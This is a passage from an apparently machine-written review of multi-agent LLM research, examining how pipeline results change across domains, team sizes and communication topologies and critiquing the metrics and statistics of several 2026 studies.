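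Links carried over from another domain do little harm, partly because pruning adds little accuracy in the first place. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, pruning raised average accuracy over that of the full team by 3.0 points with Llama 3 8B, and by about one point with two larger models. Roles, however, can contain instructions that make no sense in another domain. In one log, an agent with the role of "Legal Text Extractor" tries to calculate the efficiency of a heat engine.

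The name "topological overfitting" is therefore misleading if topology means who can message whom, because most of the measured fault lies in the roles. "Overfitting" is also questionable, since it usually means that a system has learned the quirks of a small sample, so more data should help. When So and colleagues trained AgentDropout on 200 questions instead of 60, the average score on tests from other domains rose by about one point for two training domains and fell by 0.5 to 4.3 points for the other four. A commonsense pipeline that answers "True" or "False" has learned something correct about its own domain, and more questions from that domain would only reinforce it.

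### Illusory coordination

A pipeline can also keep its accuracy in a new domain even when its agents no longer work together as intended, which So and colleagues call "illusory coordination". They attribute this to capable base models, which can often solve the problem in a single call whatever the other agents do. In one log, a "Validator" ignores the previous agent's work and solves the problem again from the start. When an LLM judge classified the errors in 100 logs using MAST, a taxonomy of multi-agent failures, 59.1% fell into six types related to roles and messages.

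To measure the problem, So and colleagues propose two metrics. Both use an encoder, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content have a high cosine similarity. Role Alignment for agent i is

R_i = cos(p_i, y_i) × (1 − S̄_i)

where p_i is the encoded role prompt, y_i the encoded output, and S̄_i the average similarity between that output and the outputs of the other agents. An agent scores well if its output resembles its role description and differs from what its teammates write.

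Connection Significance measures the use of incoming messages. Each message x_l gets a weight

α_il = exp(cos(x_l, y_i)) / Σ_z exp(cos(z, y_i))

where z runs over all the incoming messages, the role prompt and the question. An LLM judge then marks each message as useful (s_il = +1) or unhelpful (s_il = −1), and the metric is

O_i = Σ_l α_il s_il

A positive value should mean that the agent relied on useful messages, and a negative value that it relied on unhelpful ones.

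By these measures, the pipelines that succeed in a new domain are not always the ones that coordinate well. The legal pipeline scores 41.8% on science, better than the pipeline optimised on science, but its Role Alignment there is only 22% of its value on legal questions. The detective pipeline keeps 82% of its Role Alignment on commonsense questions, but its accuracy there is 19.5%.

Within each benchmark, the correlation of accuracy with Role Alignment lies between −0.096 and 0.113, and with Connection Significance between −0.081 and 0.123. The strongest of these explains only about 1.5% of the variation in accuracy. So and colleagues interpret the near-zero correlations as a warning that final answers don't show what happens inside a team. But the correlations would also be near zero if the metrics missed the parts of coordination that affect answers.

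The ablation gives some reason to doubt the metrics. Replacing the roles lowers accuracy by at least 8.6 points on every test, so roles clearly affect accuracy, but Role Alignment (R) hardly varies with it. The formula suggests that R can fall in a new domain even if the agent does its job, because a legal role prompt, for example, shares little vocabulary with a physics solution. R also falls when agents agree. If an output has a similarity of 0.6 to its role prompt, and its similarity to the other outputs rises from 0.5 to 0.8 because all the agents have found the right answer, R drops from 0.30 to 0.12.

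Connection Significance has a different weakness. It depends heavily on how many messages an agent receives, because cosine similarities cover a narrow range and the weights α therefore tend to be fairly even. If all inputs are equally similar to the output and the judge approves every message, an agent that receives three messages scores 0.6 and an agent that receives one scores 0.33. Similarity also doesn't establish influence, since two agents that solve a problem independently may write nearly the same thing. Deleting a message and checking whether the answer changes would test influence more directly.

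Illusory coordination is still plausible. So and colleagues note that AFlow produced remarkably simple prompts when trained on the legal and detective datasets, and that these pipelines generalised well. In the AFlow column above, the legal pipeline gained on average and the detective pipeline had the smallest average loss. The base model's ability, which a single agent would also have had, may account for most of this transfer.

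### Training for more than one domain

The simplest remedy is to mix the training questions, which So and colleagues did with all six datasets while keeping the total number the same. The table compares the resulting pipeline's average results over the six tests with those of the home-trained pipelines.

| Search method and base model | Home-trained | Multi-domain |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDropout, GPT-oss-20B | 57.5% | 56.8% |
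| AFlow, GPT-oss-20B | 52.9% | 55.6% |
| AgentDropout, Qwen3 | about 50% | 22% |
| AFlow, Qwen3 | 51.9% | 46.1% |

With GPT-oss-20B, one pipeline trained on a mix of all six domains performs roughly as well as six separate pipelines. With Qwen3, the AgentDropout version scores 70.0% on legal questions and 27.4% on the detective test, but less than 13% on each of the other four. AFlow's search was also unstable, which its average obscures, with three runs on commonsense scoring 74.7%, 20.5% and 71.2%. Mixed training is therefore a promising remedy with GPT-oss-20B but a poor one with Qwen3. It also does not test transfer to a new domain, because all six test domains were in the training mix.

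In *HieraMAS*, Yao, Li and Shen (2026) trained a multi-agent system on 25 subjects from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions, and tested it on five others. Each role in the system consists of several language models that propose answers and another that combines them. Training first selects the models for each role, then teaches a classifier to choose a network for each question from 200 random candidates.

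| Method | Seen subjects, GPT-5 Mini | Unseen, GPT-5 Mini | Seen subjects, Qwen3-80B | Unseen, Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency with chain-of-thought | 93.6% | 68% | 92.8% | 64% |
| AFlow | 91.2% | 72% | 91.2% | 68% |
| G-Designer | 92.0% | 72% | 88.8% | 68% |
| MASRouter | 88.3% | 56% | 81.7% | 68% |
| HieraMAS | 95.2% | 68% | 89.6% | 72% |

Every method does much worse on the unseen subjects, including self-consistency, which has no training to transfer. The five unseen subjects must therefore be harder, and most of the drop is not transfer loss. HieraMAS comes first with Qwen3-80B but trails AFlow and G-Designer with GPT-5 Mini. All the scores on unseen subjects are multiples of four, which would fit a test of 25 questions, or five per subject. If so, each of these leads is one correct answer.

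### Learning a starting point, or searching again

*Learning Transferable Topology Priors for Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration Across Domains* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious remedy, TopoPrior, which learns to propose a good starting team and leaves the fine-tuning to an existing search method. The researchers first run AgentDropout on questions from several domains to collect examples of successful teams. An encoder compresses each question and its team into 128 numbers, and a generator learns to reconstruct the team from them. Another training signal discourages the encoder from storing which domain a question came from. Given a new question, the generator selects roles from a pool of 13, such as "Legal Analyst" and "Physics Specialist", and proposes links between them.

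On MMLU with Llama 3 8B, this start improved four search methods by between 1.6 and 3.0 points on average and cut the tokens spent on answering by up to 40%. ARG-Designer gained the most, with accuracy rising from 65.58% to 68.53%. The gain depended on the quality of the example teams. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues instead used teams from AgentDropout stopped halfway through its training, ARG-Designer's accuracy was 64.33%, lower than with no examples. With random teams as examples, it was 60.25%.

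These tests use the same broad domains as the training. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also tested astrophysics and genomics, for which the pool has no dedicated role. TopoPrior raised ARG-Designer's accuracy from 71.4% to 73.5% in astrophysics and from 61.8% to 64.3% in genomics. Adding a specialist role raised the scores to 74.1% and 65.1%, so most of the gain came without one. However, these subjects are fairly close to the training domains, since MMLU itself includes astronomy and medical genetics. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also report gains on questions about art and the military, which are further from the training domains. They adapt a theoretical error bound for unseen domains, but only to motivate the design.

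TopoPrior fits the finding that roles are the fragile part, because it uses a prewritten pool of roles broad enough for most subjects. Creating the example teams takes about 120 million tokens and each question then saves 322, so TopoPrior reduces total token use only after about 373,000 questions.

A developer with one new domain could run the search again there. Building a separate system for every task is impractical, according to So and colleagues, but published search costs are low. Yao and colleagues spent between $14 and $29 per benchmark on AFlow, and *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) puts the cost of an AFlow search for its own specialised tasks at about $44. Getting a hundred or so questions with reliable answers may be harder. Because AFlow's results varied so much between runs, the developer should also budget for several searches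 and set aside some of those questions to choose among the results.

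## How results change with the number of agents

Developers who reuse a pipeline may change the number of agents as well as the domain. Many of the teams described so far had three to five agents, while some experiments now run dozens or hundreds. It is hard to test whether a result for three agents holds for thirty, because adding agents usually changes several other things too.

### What else changes when a team grows

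If a team has a fixed total budget of B tokens, each of its n agents gets B/n on average. Kim and colleagues report an average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, which would leave 1,600 for each of three agents or 480 for each of ten. An experimenter can instead give every agent the same budget whatever the team size, but then a larger team uses more compute, and any gain may come from the extra compute.

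Larger teams also send more messages. When every agent can write to every other, one round of discussion among n agents can involve n(n − 1) messages, which is 6 with three agents, 90 with ten and 9,900 with a hundred. When workers write only to an orchestrator, the number grows in proportion to n. In both cases some agent has to read the extra messages, so its context gets longer.

In some benchmarks, the task grows with the number of agents. If each agent brings its own share of the data, a team of 100 has to handle 50 times as much data as a team of two, and a lower score may only mean that the problem is harder.

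Four studies varied the number of agents. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of up to eight agents, and Kim and colleagues tested up to nine. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) and *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 100.

| Study | Agents | Task | Total compute | What one agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
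| Li and colleagues | 1–8 | Constant | Grows | Grows, except in one control experiment |
| Kim and colleagues | 1–9 | Constant | Meant to stay constant | Depends on the architecture |
| Grötschla and colleagues | 4–100 | Grows | Grows | Messages from its neighbours |
| Liu and colleagues | 2–100 | Grows | Grows | A constant share of the data, plus whatever others send |

Even if all these quantities stayed constant, each new copy of the same model would probably add less than the one before, because copies tend to make similar choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

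A standard formula from statistics shows how much this can matter. If n agents each make an estimate and any two of their errors have correlation ρ, averaging the estimates is only as good as averaging

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, three agents count as 2.1, ten as 3.6 and a hundred as 4.8, and no team ever counts as more than five. A team that only pools opinions should therefore level off as it grows. For its accuracy to fall, something else has to go wrong.

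### Teams of one to eight agents

Li and colleagues report such a fall in SIMAS, their deliberately simple system. The agents speak in a fixed order for three rounds, each reading the question and everything the others have written. The first agent then gives the final answer. The agents share a base model, but each has its own personality, beliefs and expertise.

A team of n agents makes 3n + 1 model calls, so a single agent makes 4 calls and eight agents make 25. The amount the agents read grows much faster. If all replies are equally long, the agents read 3n(3n + 1)/2 earlier replies in total, which is 6 for one agent and 300 for eight.

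Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy rises as the first few agents correct each other and add new perspectives, then falls as coordination overhead outweighs these benefits. This overhead consists of redundant messages, conflicting messages and extra tokens. They limit the conclusion to sufficiently capable models, because the small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 (8 and 7 billion parameters) only got worse as the team grew.

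The larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, does not fit the inverted U very well either. These are some of its scores on MMLU exam subjects.

| Subject | One agent | Intermediate team | Eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | 58.82% | – | 25.49% |
| Abstract algebra | 52.94% | 45.10% (three agents) | 25.49% |
| College computer science | 56.86% | 45.10% (six agents) | 27.45% |
| Philosophy | 94.12% | 60.78% (four agents) | 74.51% |

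The single agent scores highest in every row. On philosophy, scores fall and then rise as agents are added, which Li and colleagues attribute to agents in large teams repeating the answer the model already favoured. On college physics, the best Llama team has seven agents and scores 50.98% in one appendix, but has four agents and scores 60.78% in another.

One of their transcripts shows how a discussion can lose a correct solution. Three agents had to find all the roots of a polynomial in arithmetic modulo 5, which only requires trying the numbers 0 to 4. They checked 0 and 1 correctly. One agent then tested 2 on a different polynomial, and none of them noticed the error or tried 3 or 4. In the last round they praised each other's analysis as thorough, although they had missed the root at 4. A single agent could make the same mistake, but here each agent treated the others' work as finished.

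#### How strong is the evidence for an inverted U?

Li and colleagues asked 17 questions per subject and ran each configuration three times, so each score is based on 51 answers. The falls in the table are large even for a sample this small. On formal logic, for example, correct answers drop from 30 to 13. This is reasonable evidence that large SIMAS teams do badly with Llama 70B on these questions, but the evidence that scores rise with team size before they fall is much weaker.

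Li and colleagues claim the inverted U only for systems they call "sufficiently driven", meaning those in which at least two team sizes match or beat the single agent's score. This criterion contributes to the problem because it selects cases partly by their outcome.

If team size had no effect and the eight scores were random draws from the same distribution, the single agent would rank third or lower in three-quarters of experiments, which would therefore count as sufficiently driven. In six-sevenths of those, a team of two to seven agents would score highest, so random variation alone would often look like an inverted U.

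Li and colleagues also tested whether longer contexts explain the decline. They reran the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on three subjects, padding the history with neutral filler to the same total length for every team size. If length alone caused the decline, padding should have removed it. On abstract algebra, accuracy still rose from 60.78% with two agents to 72.55% with four, then fell to 64.71% with eight. They conclude that coordination overhead, rather than context length, causes the decline.

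This is a sensible control, but the result is too noisy to settle the question. Accuracy fell from 72.55% to 64.71%, or from 37 correct answers to 33. If all the answers are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about nine percentage points, which is larger than the fall. Repeating the same 17 questions also gives little information about how the teams would do on other questions.

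Another weakness is that the steep declines above come from Llama, while Li and colleagues say Qwen handles long contexts better. Length may still have affected Qwen. Its college physics score peaked at 86.27% in the ordinary runs, but stayed at 72.55% with three to six agents in the padded runs.

Another check used AutoGen, a software framework in which any agent can address the whole group and the next speaker is chosen during the discussion. With Llama 70B, accuracy on abstract algebra was 75.00% with four and five agents and 50.00% with six. On philosophy, it fell from 94.12% with two agents to 86.67% with eight. But no whole number of correct answers out of 51 gives 75.00%, 50.00% or 86.67%. These scores must be based on a different number of answers, so accuracy may not be comparable across team sizes.

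In SIMAS, too, another factor varied with the number of agents. The prompt that generates the profiles requires the last agent to be aggressive, so the share of aggressive agents falls from one in two in the smallest team to one in eight in the largest.

Even the best team size did not always beat a single model. On abstract algebra with Llama 70B, a single model that reasoned step by step outperformed SIMAS at every team size.

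### Up to nine agents, and a formula for larger teams

The main experiment by Kim and colleagues used three workers per team, so it provides little evidence about the effect of team size. In their regression, which predicts performance from a system's properties, the estimated effect of the number of agents is close to zero (0.040, 95% interval −0.074 to 0.155). But the number of agents only ranged from one to four and depended on the architecture, so the effects of team size and architecture are hard to separate.

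A smaller set of runs used one, three, five, seven or nine agents with two Gemini models. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then declined. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the decentralised team peaked earlier, and the centralised team gained little beyond five agents. The best team size therefore depended on both the model and the architecture, even within one model family.

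Kim and colleagues also offer a formula for the number of reasoning turns T that a team of n agents takes:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

For six agents, the formula gives 2.72 × 6.5^1.724, or about 69 turns. For ten, it gives about 157, nearly 22 times the 7.2 turns of a single agent. If ten agents had to share 4,800 tokens, they would have about 31 tokens per turn. Kim and colleagues infer a "hard resource ceiling" beyond three or four agents, where communication uses up the budget for reasoning.

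The formula's predictions for small teams can be compared with the averages they measured. Here the orchestrator counts as an agent.

| Architecture | Agents | Measured turns | Turns from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| Independent | 3 | 11.4 | 23.6 |
| Decentralised | 3 | 26.1 | 23.6 |
| Centralised | 4 | 27.7 | 36.4 |
| Hybrid | 4 | 44.3 | 36.4 |

Kim and colleagues report that the formula explains 97.4% of the variation (R²), but on these five averages it explains only about 66%. They may have averaged the results across architectures at each team size first, but that would leave three points, and a curve with three adjustable parameters can fit three rising points closely whatever the true relationship is.

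The averages also mix the effect of team size with the effect of architecture. The increase from 11.4 to 26.1 turns is between teams that both have three agents, so it comes entirely from the architecture. A power law through only the single agent and the independent team predicts 19 turns for ten agents, while one through only the single agent and the hybrid team predicts 147. The published interval for ten agents, 143 to 172 turns, covers only uncertainty about the exponent, not the possibility that a power law is the wrong curve or that each architecture needs its own curve.

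The number of turns also depends on limits the experimenters set. They gave the decentralised team three rounds of debate, with three iterations per agent in each round. If these limits stay the same for larger teams, three agents can use 27 iterations, six can use 54 and ten can use 90. A turn may not correspond exactly to an iteration, but the total allowed grows in proportion to the number of agents, which gives no reason to expect an exponent of 1.724.

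Larger teams need more coordination, and a fixed budget must eventually become too small for them. But the formula is weak evidence about the team size at which that happens. The peak at seven agents with Gemini 2.0 Flash also fits poorly with a ceiling of three or four, unless the larger teams in those runs had more compute.

### Networks of up to 100 agents

AgentsNet, the benchmark by Grötschla and colleagues, tests coordination itself. Each agent is a point in a network and can exchange messages only with its neighbours. There are five tasks, taken from the theory of distributed computing:

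- choose groups so that no two neighbours are in the same one
- form pairs until no two unpaired neighbours remain
- pick a minimal set of coordinators so that every link has one on at least one end
- elect a single leader
- agree on either 0 or 1

After a fixed number of rounds, every agent gives its final answer, and the run counts as a success only if the whole network's solution is correct.

Grötschla and colleagues tested ten models on networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents, and performance generally dropped as the network grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, solving 80% of the problems overall, while Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 48%. They tested only Gemini 2.0 Flash on larger networks. Its success rate fell smoothly from 20 agents onward and was close to zero on all five tasks with 100 agents.

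An all-or-nothing score falls as the network grows, even if each agent remains just as reliable. If each agent does its part correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, a network of n agents succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.95, that is 81% for 4 agents, 44% for 16 and 0.6% for 100. With p = 0.99, a network of 100 would still succeed 37% of the time. Real errors are not independent, but success can be near zero at 100 agents without individual agents becoming less reliable.

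The transcripts show agents hindering each other. In one run with eight agents, Kyle and Dorothy each told the other they planned to pair with someone else. Both plans fell through, but neither wrote to the other again, and both reported that no partner was available. In larger networks, information has more opportunities to become outdated in this way, and a single case is enough to fail the run.

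Silo-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, is closer to practical work with large amounts of data. It splits the input to a computation among 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents, who must exchange messages to find the answer. Its 30 tasks fall into three levels of difficulty. The easiest need only a summary of everyone's data, such as the largest number. Middle-level tasks, such as running totals, depend mainly on exchanges between neighbouring agents. The hardest, such as sorting all the data, may need every agent to hear from every other. The amount of data per agent stays the same, so the total grows with the number of agents.

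With DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest of the three models tested, success on the easiest tasks was still above 40% with 100 agents, but on the hardest tasks it reached zero with 50. Even with the same model and benchmark, results from the easy tasks would have been a poor guide to how team size affected the hard ones.

Liu and colleagues compare each team with a single agent that sees all the data. They measure the loss from coordination as

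1 − (success rate of the team) / (success rate of the single agent)

For GPT-OSS-120B, a team of two loses 15% to 49% of the single agent's success rate, and a team of 50 loses 80% to 100% on the two harder levels. Comparing teams with a single agent helps to separate the difficulty of coordination from the difficulty of the task, but it favours the single agent, which has all the data in one context window. The comparison applies only when the data fits in that window, and data is usually split among agents because it is too large to fit.

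They also argue that large teams gather information but fail to combine it, citing the 8% to 16% partial credit that answers still earn on the hardest tasks with 50 or more agents. This is weak support because partial credit on these tasks is the length of the longest correctly ordered subsequence as a share of the whole, and a list of 500 numbers in random order would earn about 8%.

The easiest tasks provide better evidence. On these, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 88% partial credit but only 62% success, so agents often came close to the right answer without getting it exactly.

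Agents can also fail to help each other when they have no conflict of interest. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models in an environment where agents are told to help each other and lose nothing by doing so. A model's capability did not predict how well it cooperated, so a stronger base model may not fix poor teamwork.

Performance can improve before it declines as agents are added. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes an experiment with 4 to 128 agents on one synthetic task, in which performance improved up to 16 agents and then declined. NTT Research cautions that the number 16 is specific to that task, model and communication design. That caution seems right, given that Kim and colleagues found that performance peaked at seven agents with one model and at fewer with another.

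### Do newer models cope better with large teams?

Gemini 2.0 Flash is old by late 2026, so its failure at 100 agents may not apply to current models. In 2026, Anthropic tested newer models differently, asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game together over 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Every group had the same task and time limit, but total computing power increased with the number of agents.

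As groups grew, they merged a smaller share of their pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code), which was one measure of coordination. The share fell steeply for the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

Newer models merged most of their changes even in groups of 80. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflict by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files. A team size limit measured with one generation of models may therefore not hold for the next.

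However, merging code does not guarantee a good product. The games were poor with every model, and the test had no single-agent baseline, so it does not show that 80 agents were worth using.

Large groups have an easier time when members do not depend on each other's work. Anthropic also had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws while sharing a forum. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws at a roughly constant rate, using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, but their search was limited to the core code. On that code, the two approaches used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Anthropic tried only one group size, so this is evidence that 45 agents can work productively, but not that 45 is better than ten.

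### Evidence that large groups can hold up

MacNet, an older system from 2024, scaled to more than a thousand agents, and its performance followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off without a decline. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast with SIMAS to how information moves between agents. In SIMAS, every agent reads everything, while MacNet arranges its agents in a network without loops and passes information only locally, which keeps each agent's context from growing out of control.

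If that explanation is right, the two results are compatible, because they come from different rules about which agents read each other's output, and n means something different under each. A developer who adds agents to a SIMAS-like chat should expect trouble at a smaller team size than one who adds them to a network with local links. Levelling off is also a limit, since on the flat part of a logistic curve each new agent costs money but barely improves results.

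ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* reports a 2026 study by De Marzo and colleagues in which agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed coordinated in a group of 1,000, the largest group size tested. More capable models generally maintained consensus in larger groups than less capable ones did.

This seems to contradict AgentsNet, where groups of 100 agents almost always failed to agree on 0 or 1. But De Marzo's agents only watched a stream of simple choices, while the AgentsNet agents had to write messages to their neighbours and agree unanimously within a fixed number of rounds. The two studies also used different base models. De Marzo describes the result as "a basic ingredient" and says it does not show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

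Group size can also affect which answer agents settle on, so a group of 100 may agree as readily as a group of ten but on a different answer. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can magnify the biases of individual models, create new ones or overturn a model's own preference, and that these effects change nonlinearly with group size.

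Two recent systems were tested at more ordinary team sizes. MACRO-LLM, a framework for collaboration between agents, remained stable from 8 to 32 agents. TodyComm, a method that learns how agents should communicate, was trained on teams of four and tested on teams of six. This is a direct test of transfer because the training included no teams of six, but it adds only two agents. A more demanding test would predict the performance of a much larger team from runs with small ones, as Anchan and Sen did for longer tasks, and then run the large team to check.

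## How results change with topology and software framework

Two teams with the same number of agents and the same base model can still differ in topology, meaning which agents read which others' work. Comparing them should show how topology affects results, but a new topology often comes with new roles, more rounds or different software.

### One wrong number in three teams

Suppose three workers analyse a company, and one of them misreads its debt as $40 million instead of $400 million.

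In the independent team that Kim and colleagues tested, nobody compares the three reports, so the wrong figure goes straight into the final answer.

In the centralised team, the orchestrator may notice that one worker's debt figure of $40 million is far too low for the interest payments another worker found, and send the first worker back to the filing. If the orchestrator misses the conflict, no worker can point it out, because the workers never see each other's findings.

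In the decentralised team, the other two workers read the figure in the next round. Either can challenge it, but either can also accept it and change a correct analysis to match it, as debating agents often did in the study by Wynn and colleagues.

Checking can therefore remove errors or add them. Let a be the chance that a worker's finding is right, c the chance that the orchestrator corrects a wrong finding, and q the chance that it drops or spoils a right one. The finding is right in the final answer with probability

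a(1 − q) + (1 − a)c

which is higher than a only if c/q > a/(1 − a). If workers are right 60% of the time, c only has to be 1.5 times q. If they are right 90% of the time, it has to be nine times q. The same links could thus help a team of weak workers and harm a team of strong ones.

### Coordination measurements by architecture

Kim and colleagues measured how much coordination each architecture needed. The last column below is calculated from their success rates, which match the means for the four larger benchmarks.

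| Architecture | Success rate | Overhead | Messages per turn | Error amplification, from traces | Error amplification, by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 0% | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 0 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 263% | 0.41 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 285% | 0.39 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 0.24 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

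Overhead, the number of extra turns a team takes relative to the single agent's 7.2, is a poor guide to how much the agents communicate. The hybrid team takes far more turns than the decentralised and centralised teams, but all three send between 10.6 and 10.8 messages per task (messages per turn multiplied by turns).

The measurements also add to the doubts about how well Kim and colleagues equalised compute. They say that all systems used the same total of reasoning tokens. If so, the hybrid team's success per thousand tokens would be about 3% lower than the single agent's, matching the difference in their success rates, but it is 80% lower. The figure may also count prompts and messages, but then the teams used several times as much computation in total as the single agent.

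### Why error amplification is 17.2 by one measure and 1.2 by another

The task measure compares how often systems fail:

A_task = (1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single)

where P is the success rate. For the independent team this is 0.630/0.534, or 1.18. Kim and colleagues put the range at about 1.1 to 1.3, although the success rates in the table give slightly lower values.

They describe the trace measure as the extra computation that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in execution traces. It cannot be a ratio of failure rates. The single agent already fails 53.4% of tasks, so the amplification could not exceed 1.87 even if a team failed every task.

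The figure of 17.2 is hard to interpret even as a measure of wasted work. The independent team takes only 58% more turns than the single agent. Its workers do not communicate, and its rate of coordination failures in Kim and colleagues' own error classification is 0%, compared with 1.8% for the centralised team and 12.4% for the hybrid.

Claims about reliability need the task measure because they concern how often a system gives wrong answers. By that measure, the centralised team has a modest advantage over the independent team and none over a single agent. The task measure also shows differences between domains, which the trace measure cannot show because Kim and colleagues use the same value for each architecture on every benchmark. The independent team, which has the worst trace score, fails about 0.7 times as often as the single agent on Finance-Agent and 1.9 times as often on PlanCraft.

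The error classification is better evidence that orchestrators catch mistakes. The rate of logical contradictions is 9.1% in the centralised team and 16.8% in the independent team. The rate of failures to use earlier information is 8.3% in the centralised team and 24.1% in the independent team.

In the regression, the trace measure has no significant effect on performance (p = 0.66), and Kim and colleagues conclude that efficiency and overhead better explain the differences between architectures. But the regression has the same problem here as with team size, because six of its quantities have one value per architecture and there are only five architectures. The result is therefore weak evidence for or against an effect of error propagation.

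### Chains, trees and converging graphs

The orchestrator's other possible mistake, dropping a correct finding, is a main subject of *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for software and data engineering. The study tested four models on 900 tasks with five topologies, including converging graphs, in which several agents send their work to one agent that merges it, and custom graphs, which have links designed for the particular task.

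Two of their tests measure how information spreads between linked agents. In the first, one agent receives a tracer, such as the identifier of a security rule, and the score is how far the tracer travels through the graph. In the second, one agent receives a false fact, and the score is the share of later replies that rely on it. The table shows scores averaged across the four models.

| Topology | Tracer survival | Replies relying on the false fact |
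|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100% | 32% |
| Custom graph | 95% | 26% |
| Linear chain | 76% | 29% |
| Branching tree | 73% | 23% |
| Converging graph | 54% | 16% |

The converging graph is the worst topology at preserving a true constraint (the tracer) and the best at stopping a false fact. Nine of the ten pairs of topologies rank in opposite order on the two tests. This makes sense if links carry true and false information equally well, but the evidence is weaker for false facts, because topology significantly affected their spread only with Llama 3.1 8B, while it significantly affected tracer survival with all four models.

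Mazumder and colleagues examined the 90 runs in which a converging graph failed to deliver the tracer fully. In 47 of them, at least one agent passed the tracer to the merging agent, which left it out. For example, one agent specified that all software images must come from an approved private registry, but the merging agent wrote a complete deployment file without that restriction. A validity check on the file would not have caught the omission.

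Another 22 tracers disappeared before the merge. In 21 cases, the first agent never mentioned the tracer in any message, so those losses can't be attributed to the graph.

The converging graph had the lowest tracer survival with every model. Whether this holds across tasks is unknown, because Mazumder and colleagues wrote each task for one topology and never ran the same task on two graphs. They balanced domains and difficulty across topologies, but differences in survival could still come partly from the tasks rather than the links. The fully connected graph's perfect score is also partly a result of its structure, since no agent is more than one step from the tracer.

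### Eight graphs with the same number of links

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) tests topology more cleanly. Sixteen agents, all running on gpt-oss-120b, search a 101-by-101 grid for cells with high payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 100. In each of 15 rounds, every agent picks a cell after seeing its own past results and those of three neighbours.

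All eight graphs have 24 links, and the roles and prompts are the same in each. They differ in average path length (the mean number of links between two agents), which ranges from 2.20 to 3.87. In an earlier experiment with people, groups did better on graphs with shorter paths, where discoveries spread faster.

With the default prompt, the agents showed no clear benefit from shorter paths. In 7,677 of 7,680 cases, their first choice was the exact centre of the grid, so neighbours at first had no new information to share. He et al. then added a sentence to the prompt asking each agent to choose its first cell at random. This raised the average payoff by 9.44 points, while the total effect of path length across the eight graphs was less than 3 points.

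Payoffs fell by 1.37 points for each extra step of average path length with random starts (p = 0.003), and by 0.41 points without them (p = 0.62). The slopes differ by 0.96, with a standard error of about 0.5 if the two estimates are independent, so the evidence that the graph matters only when agents start in different places is weaker than it looks from the p-values alone.

The graph had no detectable effect on payoffs in the last round. Agents with random starts copied a neighbour's position in 86% of their later choices, compared with 54% for people. Most of the group was soon searching the same area, and this happened sooner in graphs with shorter paths.

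The advantage of shorter paths did not change detectably across three levels of difficulty, although an older simulation had predicted that it would reverse on harder landscapes. This is some evidence that the ordering is stable, but only within one kind of task, since He and colleagues did not test planning or coding.

### Five topologies with optimised prompts

The effect of topology is harder to isolate when developers also tune the agents. In *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model*, Cai, Xian and colleagues (2026) present UniMASO, which chooses a prompt and a base model for each agent. They tested it in independent, centralised, sequential, decentralised and dynamic teams, and compared it with teams that ran entirely on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Three of the average scores over five benchmarks follow.

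| Topology | DeepSeek-V4-Pro throughout | UniMASO |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 70.08 | 70.37 |
| Centralised | 69.79 | 70.40 |
| Decentralised | 66.96 | 66.58 |

The first two are too close to rank, and the decentralised team is about three to four points behind in both columns. But in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the decentralised team had the highest average success rate of all five architectures. The two studies used different models and benchmarks, so the reversal has no single obvious cause, but it is a reason not to expect topology rankings to carry over from one study to another.

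An average over five benchmarks can also hide reversals between them. Cai and colleagues report scores on each benchmark for a single agent and a centralised team that use the same model and prompt optimiser. The team leads by 1.2 points on hard mathematics, 6.1 on graduate-level science, 1.8 on function calls and 1.6 on multi-hop questions, but trails by 5.3 on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench. It also trails on LiveCodeBench with a second optimiser and with none. Which system scores higher appears to depend on the task, although the programming set is small. The team also costs nearly seven times as much in price-weighted tokens.

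Changes that leave the links between agents intact can affect results as much as changes to the links themselves. When Cai and colleagues chose the prompts first and the models afterwards, instead of both together, the centralised team's average fell from 70.40 to 66.39. That drop is slightly larger than UniMASO's gap between the centralised and decentralised teams.

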